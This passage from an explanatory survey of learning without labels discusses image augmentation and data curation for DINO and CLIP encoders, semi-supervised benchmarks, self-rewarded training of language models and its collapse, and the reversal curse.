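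- **Original:** every crop of a photograph gets its own random changes, such as recolouring, blurring and mirror flips.
- **Shared:** all crops of a photograph get the same changes.
- **Crop and resize:** the program only takes crops, at random zoom levels.
- **Crop:** the program only takes crops, all at the same zoom level.

The comparison between the original and shared settings separates two possible benefits of augmentation. Both settings make the collection more varied, but only the original one trains the encoder to match crops with different colours. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 1.3 points lower in the shared setting after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, and 0.4 points lower after training on the 142 million used for DINOv2. The drop should have been much larger if an encoder had to learn to ignore colour. With the larger collection, the four settings reached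 84.4%, 84.0%, 83.5% and 83.4%. In earlier work on ImageNet alone, training with only resized crops lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 27.6 points and BYOL's by 13.1.

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by making a small collection effectively larger, as they do in supervised training. Some of the earlier failures may also have come from poorly chosen training settings. On ImageNet alone, their network with resized crops reached 49.6% with settings meant for large collections and 78.7% with settings meant for small ones. Van Assel and colleagues' theorem that more data cannot make up for badly matched augmentations need not conflict with these results, because it assumes a representation with no spare capacity.

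This weakens Lao's case about the designer, but not the whole argument. Recolouring and blurring are optional when there are enough photographs, but the training still uses cropping, which assumes that two parts of a picture belong together. That assumption caused the problem with chairs and tables. The photographs are also still selected. People assembled ImageNet and its larger version, and the 142 million images came from a search for pictures similar to those in such collections. The experiment therefore shows that a large, selected collection can replace most hand-made distortions, but not that a large unselected one could.

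Even when an augmentation improves average results, it can train an encoder to discard information that matters for a particular task. Lao gives the example of mirror flipping, which doesn't change whether an image shows a fox but can turn a "left" road sign into a "right" one. Training an encoder to match flipped images encourages it to represent the two signs alike, although a driver must tell them apart.

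Moutakanni and colleagues ran a test on road signs, and the results only partly fit this example. Accuracy was 80.3% with their original augmentations, which included flips, and 85.1% with plain crops. But it was lowest, at 76.3%, with resized crops, which also left out flips. Flips therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, and the random zoom seems to have done more harm. On chest X-rays, plain crops beat the original augmentations in three of four collections, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Distortions designed for everyday photographs may therefore do some harm on other kinds of images, but these differences are small.

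### Two billion images with and without captions

Captions are another way for human knowledge to enter training. CLIP, which trains on them, used to do better than image-only encoders when a system had to answer questions about pictures. Many researchers attributed this to the language in the captions, but CLIP had also trained on different and much larger collections. To separate the two explanations, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of encoder on the same 2 billion images from the web. Only CLIP received the captions. The image-only encoders used DINOv2's method, and the researchers also trained some of these on ImageNet. The table shows average scores on 16 sets of questions about images:

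| Parameters in the encoder | Image-only, web images | CLIP, same images with captions | Image-only, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 46.4 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 46.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | not reported |

Image-only training passes CLIP at 5 billion parameters, but by only 0.3 points. CLIP's scores vary by 0.9 points with no clear trend, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. The steady improvement of the image-only encoders is more convincing, and the largest one reached 55.2 when trained for four times as long. The average also hides differences between types of question. At 7 billion parameters, CLIP was still 4 points ahead on questions about text and charts, while the image-only encoder was 6 points ahead on questions that depend mostly on looking carefully, such as where objects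 are.

When trained on ImageNet, larger encoders did no better than small ones. ImageNet differs from the web collection in both size and variety, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. The encoders trained on ImageNet also did worse on ImageNet's classification test than those trained on web images. This limits what can be concluded from Lao's graph, since here a larger and less object-centred collection gave better results on an object-centred test.

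### Where language still entered

Fan and colleagues took their web images from MetaCLIP, a collection built to reproduce the data behind CLIP, so the images were not a random sample. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) explains that this kind of selection searches captions for words on a keyword list, then resamples the collection so that common keywords do not dominate it. Captions therefore determined which images the image-only encoders trained on, although those encoders never received a caption. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment as scaling "without data curation", but Fan and colleagues say that the MetaCLIP procedure curated their data, and they leave uncurated collections to future work.

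Another of their experiments shows how much the selection of images can matter. They asked SmolVLM2, a small model that answers questions about images, whether each picture contained readable text, and kept the 50.3% for which it answered yes. A stricter question, about charts, tables and documents, kept only 1.3%, or about 26 million images. They then trained encoders with 2 billion parameters on each selection, repeating images so that every encoder trained on 2 billion in total:

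| Training | Text and charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only, all images | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Image-only, images with text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Image-only, charts and documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 53.0 |

The strictest selection raised the overall average by 2.9 points, more than increasing the encoder from 2 to 5 billion parameters did. It also put the image-only encoder ahead of CLIP on tasks involving text and charts, which had seemed to require language. But SmolVLM2 had learned from language, so language influenced which images were chosen even though it supplied no targets for the encoder. The benefit was less consistent for encoders with 1 billion parameters, whose overall average was higher with the looser selection than with the strict one.

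The question-answering test adds another source of supervision. An image encoder outputs only numbers, so Fan and colleagues connected each frozen encoder to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to produce answers. They then trained the connection and the language model on a large set of images with questions or instructions and their answers. They used the same procedure for every encoder, so it does not explain why one did better than another. The scores measure how much useful information a language model can learn to extract from the representation when trained on many supplied answers, much as a linear probe does on a smaller scale. They do not show that image-only training taught the encoders to answer questions.

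Fan and colleagues also compared the encoders with Llama models that had not been trained on images. They measured whether an image encoder, given pictures, and a language model, given their captions, treated the same examples as similar. The match improved as the image-only encoders trained on more web images. So before anyone supplied an answer, the encoders probably already contained some of the structure that Llama used in the test.

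### Selecting photographs by similarity

The DINO models select their photographs without using captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, started with 1.2 billion images from the web and a set of smaller collections that people had already curated. The procedure has four main steps:

1. remove near-duplicates from the web images, along with copies of photographs used in tests;
2. compute a representation of every image with a self-supervised encoder, itself pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet;
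3. for each photograph in a large curated collection, retrieve the most similar web images, typically four;
4. for smaller collections, sample web images from the groups that contain similar pictures.

This procedure uses no labels, but the curated collections strongly influence the result. About 79% of the 142 million images came directly from ImageNet-22k or were included because they resembled photographs in one of the two versions of ImageNet, according to a breakdown reproduced by Fan and colleagues. Most of the rest resembled images in collections made for particular tasks, such as recognising foods, cars or aircraft. Researchers also commonly use several of these collections to test image encoders. Oquab and colleagues justify the selection by saying that uncurated data usually makes the features much worse.

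DINOv3, from August 2025, provides a direct test of that claim. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. One way of selecting from them was to group the images by their DINOv2 representations and sample evenly across the groups, which gave 1.7 billion images and required no example collection. Another was to retrieve images similar to those in chosen collections, as for DINOv2. The final mixture combined both and added some public collections directly. In a shortened training run, the results were:

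| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | Species (iNaturalist) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Evenly sampled groups | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to chosen collections | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Without selection, the encoder was 2.4 points behind on ImageNet, but 17 points behind on species and 23 on landmarks. A large collection of ordinary photographs seems to be enough for common objects, but particular birds or buildings are probably too rare in it unless the collection is rebalanced. Sampling evenly across groups of images recovered nearly all of the loss on landmarks without any examples of what to look for, which suggests that much of the benefit of curation comes from variety rather than from people's choice of categories. The groups still depended on DINOv2, though, whose training images had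 been chosen largely for their resemblance to ImageNet.

ImageNet also remained part of the training data. One in ten of DINOv3's training batches contained only photographs from the standard version of ImageNet, without their labels. The main training stage ran for a million steps with 4,096 images in each, so every ImageNet photograph would have appeared about 320 times. An image from the 1.7 billion would have appeared at most about twice, on average.

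Newer projects still select data in these ways. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reduces 2 billion web images to 161 million by following DINOv2's approach, and uses DINOv2 to identify similar images. *SigLino* (2025) uses DINOv3 to group images and select a balanced set of 200 million. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet-22k helped select the images for DINOv2, which helped select those for DINOv3, which helped select a collection for other models. Decisions about what belonged in ImageNet can therefore affect a model several steps later, even if nobody has given that model a label.

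## Tests of self-training, from image benchmarks to language models that grade themselves

In early tests of semi-supervised learning, labels often influenced a model without appearing among its training examples. The usual test starts with a fully labelled dataset, hides most of the labels, and compares a semi-supervised method with supervised training on the labels that remain. Oliver, Odena and colleagues found in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) that such tests made the methods of the time look better than they were.

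### Tuned baselines and hidden labels

Oliver and colleagues trained the same network with several methods and with a baseline, supervised training on the labelled images alone. They gave each one 1,000 trials to find good settings. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 20.3% for the baseline and 16.4% for the Π-model, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered versions of an image. An earlier paper had reported that the same method reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 12.4%. The gap shrank from 22 points to 4, mainly because the baseline was better.

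Unlabelled images still helped. The best method reached an error of 13.1% on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it cut the error from 12.8% to 5.4% with 1,000 labels. But on CIFAR-10, a larger network with stronger safeguards against overfitting came close without any unlabelled images, at 13.4%. A network pretrained on ImageNet's labels did slightly better than the best method, at 12.1%, or 12.9% when the pretraining left out categories similar to those in CIFAR-10. Pretraining gave no convincing benefit on house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

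Hiding labels also guarantees that every unlabelled image belongs to one of the categories of interest. In practice, someone who wants to recognise ten people could collect thousands of unlabelled faces, but few would belong to those ten. Oliver and colleagues simulated this problem using labelled images of six kinds of animal and unlabelled images that came partly from other categories, such as vehicles. Adding the unlabelled images sometimes made the network perform worse than it did without them, although the researchers did not retune the methods for this case.

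The hidden labels were in the validation set, the labelled examples researchers use to choose settings such as the step size. SVHN's standard validation set has about 7,000 images, and many papers used all of it while allowing their methods only 1,000 labels for training. These tests therefore used about 8,000 labels, and anyone who really had that many would train on most of them. The validation labels weren't used to compute gradients, but they affected the final network whenever a researcher kept the settings that scored best on them.

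A realistically small validation set creates a different problem. With n validation examples, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by p or more is at most

$$2e^{-2np^2}$$

By this formula, a researcher would need nearly 20,000 examples to be 95% sure of an error rate to within one percentage point, and the methods often differed by about one point. Comparing methods on the same images removes some of the noise, but Oliver and colleagues still could not reliably rank the methods with a validation set a tenth the size of the training set.

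These figures are out of date. Two years later, FixMatch did much better with far fewer labels. Engineers have also since stopped training most image classifiers from random weights, which changes what unlabelled images contribute.

### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with two pretrained encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. They chose six image datasets on which the frozen encoders did poorly, including satellite images, eye scans and driving scenes. They tested each dataset with two amounts of labelled data, which ranged across the datasets from 1 to 80 labels per category. They compared fine-tuning on those labels alone with four semi-supervised methods: FixMatch, two successors that adjust its confidence threshold, and FineSSL, which was designed for pretrained models.

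Choosing settings with seven label-free measures, some of which assess how clearly the representations form groups, avoided the hidden use of labels. It brought the methods to within 2.6 points of their best possible accuracy on average, compared with 8.9 points for settings chosen at random.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the 12 tests. LoRA and AdaptFormer fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights and leaving the encoder's own weights unchanged.

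| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-training, one model's pseudo-labels | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| Self-training, pooled pseudo-labels | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

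With DINOv2, ignoring the unlabelled images worked better on average than any of the four established methods. With CLIP, only SoftMatch was consistently better than labels alone. But the results varied widely between tasks. With DINOv2 and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite images from 63.1% to 79.5%, but lowered it from 71.7% to 27.9% on a task about depth in driving scenes. The cluster assumption may explain the difference. Satellite images of harbours probably look alike, whereas driving scenes may look alike because the streets are similar, even when the distance to an object differs.

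Zhang and colleagues address this by pooling pseudo-labels from several models. They fine-tune both encoders in both ways on the labelled images, which gives four classifiers. Each classifier assigns one category to every unlabelled image, and the target is each category's share of the votes. If three classifiers choose "harbour" and one chooses "river", the target is 0.75 for harbour and 0.25 for river. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of a pretrained encoder on all the pseudo-labels, without a confidence threshold.

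Pooling works because the classifiers make different mistakes, so the others often outvote a single classifier's error. Averaging votes worked better than averaging probabilities, which can let one overconfident classifier dominate. But the comparison with the other methods is slightly uneven, because a DINOv2 encoder trained on pooled pseudo-labels also learns from CLIP's predictions, which draw on the captions in CLIP's pretraining. Some of the gain therefore comes from a second pretrained model rather than from the unlabelled images.

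In *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026), Liu, Fang and colleagues argue that pretrained encoders have changed the purpose of semi-supervised learning. The encoder already has good features, they say, so the main difficulty is adapting them without being misled by wrong pseudo-labels. Their method trains separate sets of added weights on confident, uncertain and doubtful pseudo-labels, to keep the doubtful ones from distorting what the network learns from the others.

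### Rewarding the most common answer

Language models can also train on their own answers, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In mathematics, the program normally compares the final answer with a known correct one, which serves as a label.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the known answer with a vote among the model's own answers. They sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common one as the pseudo-label, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader test. The model trained on the test questions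 themselves, but without their answers. Training on one mathematics test also improved results on others, so the model had not only adapted to particular questions.

A vote helps only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's samples are independent. The table shows how often the majority is right when each sample has a 60% or a 40% chance of being right:

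| Samples | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More samples make the first model's pseudo-label more reliable and the second model's almost certainly wrong. The harm depends on the second model's wrong samples agreeing with each other. If they were spread evenly over six different answers, each would get 10% of the votes, and the correct answer would win with 40%.

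Training then strengthens whichever answer wins. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if a round of training fully optimises its reward, the majority answer's probability changes from p to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. The first model's chance of being right rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds. The second model's falls from 40% to 25%, 14% and 8%. As with the pseudo-label for the fox photograph, the update makes the model more confident in the answer it already prefers.

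A model's votes alone do not show whether the majority answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by taking too few samples from errors caused by the model favoring a wrong answer. The first kind shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but the second does not shrink. The paper's method trains more cautiously when the vote is close, which protects against only the first kind, because a model that is consistently wrong produces a decisive vote.

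Zuo and colleagues found that training could work even when most pseudo-labels were wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those a correct answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them did not match the pseudo-label and correctly received a reward of 0.

The share of correct rewards, however, does not show whether training is moving the model towards the right answer. For example, 17 of 100 samples might give the same wrong answer, while 8 give the correct one and 75 give various other wrong answers. The vote rewards the 17 and gives 0 to everything else. Three quarters of the rewards are then correct, since the 75 other wrong answers rightly get 0, but every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

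Other methods reward confidence instead of agreement. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty", the average distance between the model's probabilities for the next token and an even spread over the vocabulary. Intuitor performed as well as training with correct answers on mathematics and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty can sustain these gains, and proposes comparing certainty between answers instead.

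### Why longer training can collapse

He and colleagues tested five such rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers. Later its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Almost every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted for about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers the product of probabilities. Rewarding low entropy led to repetitive text, in which each next token is easy to predict.

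Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In an extreme test, 32 problems were chosen so that almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet its results on other mathematics tests improved.

It may seem odd that more training problems should do harm. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simplified model in which every problem has two answers, "+" and "−", and half the problems start out leaning each way. Training pushes each problem towards its preferred answer. With three samples per vote, the average size of the push is

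$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where p is the probability of "+". The push is 0.048 at a probability of 60%, peaks at 0.096 at about 79%, and falls to 0.043 at 95%.

The problems also share some weights, and one of these might make "+" slightly more likely on every problem. If that weight increases by chance, the model becomes more confident on the problems where it leans towards "+" and less confident on the others. While the model is still uncertain on all of them, greater confidence strengthens the push, so the pushes towards "+" outweigh those towards "−" and the shared weight grows further. Once the model is confident on the problems, greater confidence weakens the push, and the imbalance shrinks again.

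The outcome depends on whether the model becomes confident in its answer to each problem before the imbalance in the shared weight grows too large. With N problems, each one gets 1/N of the training signal, so confidence takes longer to build. The shared weight receives the signal from all of them and grows at the same rate whatever N is. A larger set therefore gives the imbalance more time to grow, until every problem gets the same answer. In Ding's experiments with a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less successful at predicting individual runs, where forecasts made from the network's initial state were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

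One way to avoid collapse is to check answers by a method that does not depend on the model's preferences. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes with every round, and uses external tools to correct it. He and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They had the model check its own solutions and rewarded those it accepted. Checking is much easier than solving because it takes a short calculation rather than a search. Accuracy kept improving, and an instruction-trained version rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

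### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that make sense together instead of voting on one question at a time. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and then adds or revises labels one by one. It searches for labels that maximise

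$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

The first term is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct, and α sets the balance between the terms. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, much as a constant output satisfies a self-distillation loss. The contradiction penalty helps rule this out.

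The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels they found. Accuracy on new examples was:

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | Correct labels | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | Correct labels | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One annotator per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
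| Which blog post did a man write? | Correct labels | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the third task, the correct answer for each test example was the majority opinion of four people, so a single annotator's labels did not always match it. Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model built from the model's own labels and the other using a reward model built from human labels. The two scored about the same on average, though the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced the scores, so the comparison does not directly measure users' preferences.

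The method's accuracy was no better than chance on a preference that the researchers had made up. They decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model to find the better poem without telling it this rule. Nothing in pretraining connects the quality of a poem with the sun, so there was no reason to expect the most coherent set of labels to follow the rule. A few dozen labelled pairs might have revealed the rule.

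*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work and proves that they succeed when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. It describes the search for coherent answers as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

### Rewarding consistent answers about space

People can specify how answers should be related without supplying any of the answers. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) did this for spatial questions about photographs, such as whether a chair is to the left of a table. If a program flips the photograph, the correct answer changes. If it crops the photograph without removing either object, the answer stays the same. The type of edit therefore determines whether the answers for the original and altered photographs should match, even when neither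 answer is known.

The researchers sampled eight answers to each version and paired them to expose as many inconsistencies as possible. A model that guesses would get about half the possible reward if the answers were paired randomly, but only about a fifth with this pairing.

Researchers used a consistency reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of question about indoor scenes, without using the correct answers as targets. Its average accuracy rose from 60.6% to 83.8%. The same training with correct answers reached 86.5%, so the consistency reward produced about 90% of that improvement. It also did better than training on partly wrong answers, which reached only 82.6% when the researchers deliberately reversed 20% of the correct ones.

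The result still depended on human input in two ways. The team supplied the rules about flipping and cropping, just as researchers choose the augmentations in self-supervised learning. And although the training reward contained no labels, the team used human annotations of objects' 3D positions to select clear-cut training questions, for example by requiring a minimum difference in depth.

Consistency also does not guarantee correctness. A model that always confused left with right would give opposite answers to a photograph and its mirror image, as the rule requires, but would be wrong every time. The method worked because the pretrained model was right more often than wrong, so making its answers consistent usually meant correcting the wrong ones. Uscidda and colleagues therefore describe the spatial ability as already latent in the model.

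### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Most of the evidence suggests that these methods mainly bring out what the model learned in pretraining. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Zuo et al. found that a smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems in MATH-500 but only 17 on the hardest. They suggest that the model knew too little to learn from the harder problems.

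The figures also suggest that some of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model solved 26% of the easiest problems but 36% of those of middle difficulty, so mathematical knowledge was probably not the only obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71% were correct. The model had probably learned to finish its answers and present them properly, as well as to choose better ones.

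Other results are harder to explain as the model repeating its original majority answer more often. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, the trained model's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with majority voting. As the model improved, it produced better pseudo-labels, and what it learned from one problem could help with another. An experiment by He and colleagues showed this transfer directly, when training on problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. The model had not previously preferred those correct answers, although it may already have had the methods of reasoning needed to reach them.

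A vote among a model's own answers provides no new facts about the world, but it can help the model apply its existing knowledge more reliably and work out consequences it had missed. Running a program or checking a calculation can also produce a result that contradicts the model's preferred answer.

Training with correct answers may also mostly bring out existing abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Wen and colleagues, found that pretrained models given enough attempts could solve as many problems as models trained with rewards for correct answers, or more. But training with correct answers can still reverse a model's preference for a wrong answer. In the earlier example, where the model is right 40% of the time, a program that had the correct answer would reward 40% of the model's samples. If the program instead rewarded the answer that won a vote among 101 samples, it would reward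 the correct answer in only about 2% of rounds.

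## What predicting text and video teaches

Large language models have taken learning without labels further than any other kind of model. Their training data is unusual because people chose the words that serve as targets in next-token prediction, and often wrote a task next to its solution, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation or an exercise followed by its worked answer. A model that trains on such a page gets the same target a paid annotator would have supplied, although nothing on the page marks which part is the question.

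### Tasks inside ordinary text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built an argument on this in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Learning one task means estimating p(output | input). A general system also has to know which task to perform, so it needs to estimate p(output | input, task). Language can express the task, the input and the output. For example, an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation can form one sequence of tokens, and a model that predicts the whole sequence has to predict the translation.

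Let A be the set of positions that hold the answer. The supervised loss is then the usual next-token loss, added up over those positions only:

$$L_{\text{task}} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that gives every token its true probability minimises both this loss and the loss on the whole text. Radford and colleagues therefore conclude that the best possible language model is also the best possible translator of the sentences in its text.

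The conclusion is correct for a perfect model, but a real one may stop far short of the shared minimum. Suppose five of a page's 1,000 tokens are a French translation. Lowering the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 995 tokens reduces the total by about 10. To gain as much from the translation, the model would have to make each of the five French tokens about seven times as likely. A small network may therefore lower its loss more by improving its guesses about common phrases than by learning French. Radford and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that, in preliminary experiments, large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. None of the four GPT-2 models had finished learning from its training text.

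The argument also requires the text to agree with the labels. If 60% of the web pages that answer some question get it wrong, the best predictor of web pages gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, while a model trained on correct labels would not.

GPT-2's results were promising but uneven. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the 127,000 training examples. On another test, predicting the last word of a passage, it got 52.7% right. Most of its wrong answers could have come next in the passage but could not have ended it. Filtering out common words such as "the" raised its accuracy to 63.2%. In the additional passages it got right, GPT-2 had already ranked the correct word just below the removed words, but it had not used the fact that the word had to come last.

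People wrote the text that the model was trained to predict, and their votes also helped select it. To avoid unintelligible pages, the researchers took only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three, which gave about 8 million documents.

Later models are far better at all these tasks, so the practical doubts of 2019 no longer apply. But there is still a gap between what a loss allows a model to learn and what the model actually learns in training, and it is easiest to see with simple facts.

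### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often cannot make this step. They invented facts about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so that no model could have met them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 that gave the description first, each in 30 different wordings. They also included other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned round. Then they asked questions in each direction:

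| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model had not learned even a weak association in the reverse direction. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models, other training settings and a larger data set did not help.

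When "A is B" appears in the prompt, however, the same kind of model can work out that B is A. The failure therefore lies in what training stores in the weights, not in the model's ability to draw the inference. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is "myopic". An update on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, and it doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

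They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when they gave it those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

Both figures are old, and the gap is much smaller in more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. The gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when GPT-5 could write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

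In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model might also answer these questions by checking each option in the direction it learned. For example, one of the facts is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If a question asks which band played its first gig there and "Oasis" is an option, the model can start from Oasis and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk. Intermediate reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose a band and then check it.

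### Whether labels would prevent it

Supervised learning has a limitation similar to the reversal curse, because training on pairs of input and label also teaches one direction. A classifier that has learned to answer "fox" to a photograph cannot draw a fox when given the word. The failure is more surprising in text because questions and answers have the same form there.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. Its theorem treats each fact as a supervised example, with "Alice" and "husband" as the input, "Bob" as the target, and a loss that covers only the target. After training on such pairs, a simplified one-layer transformer given "Bob" and "wife" scores Alice exactly the same as every other possible wife. The curse therefore does not depend on next-token prediction over unlabelled text.

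The proof also shows how a small change in the data can remove the curse. The trained weights form a table that shows how strongly each name in a question supports each name as an answer. Among the tables that fit the training data, gradient descent tends to find one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and is low when a few simple patterns make up the table. If the model is trained only on husbands, the entry from Bob to Alice stays at zero, because any other value would raise the norm.

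The researchers then add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who married whom. A case with one couple shows why they matter. With columns for the name in the question (Alice, Bob) and rows for the name in the answer, the table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where x is the missing entry from Bob to Alice. The norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and exactly 2 if x is 1, so the same preference for simple tables now fills in the reverse fact. The full proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites. In experiments with a pretrained model of 1 billion parameters, this kind of data raised accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to as much as 50%. The model never trained on the reversed facts.

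The choice of self-supervised objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on each text a second time with its words in reverse order and names left intact, which also helped with reversed facts.

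Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such remedies change. They compared masked prediction with a variant of next-token prediction in which a copy of the sentence with gaps comes before the complete sentence. For most facts the training data included both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Plain next-token prediction scored close to 0%. In the last column, training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for:

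| Facts | Masked prediction | Next-token prediction after a copy with gaps | Either method, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the lower two rows, the first two columns come from different models, so the objective may not explain the whole difference between them. The objective's effect is clearer in the last column, because a model could answer with A when given B only if training had sometimes required it to predict A from B. Masked prediction helps because it happens to train the model to do this.

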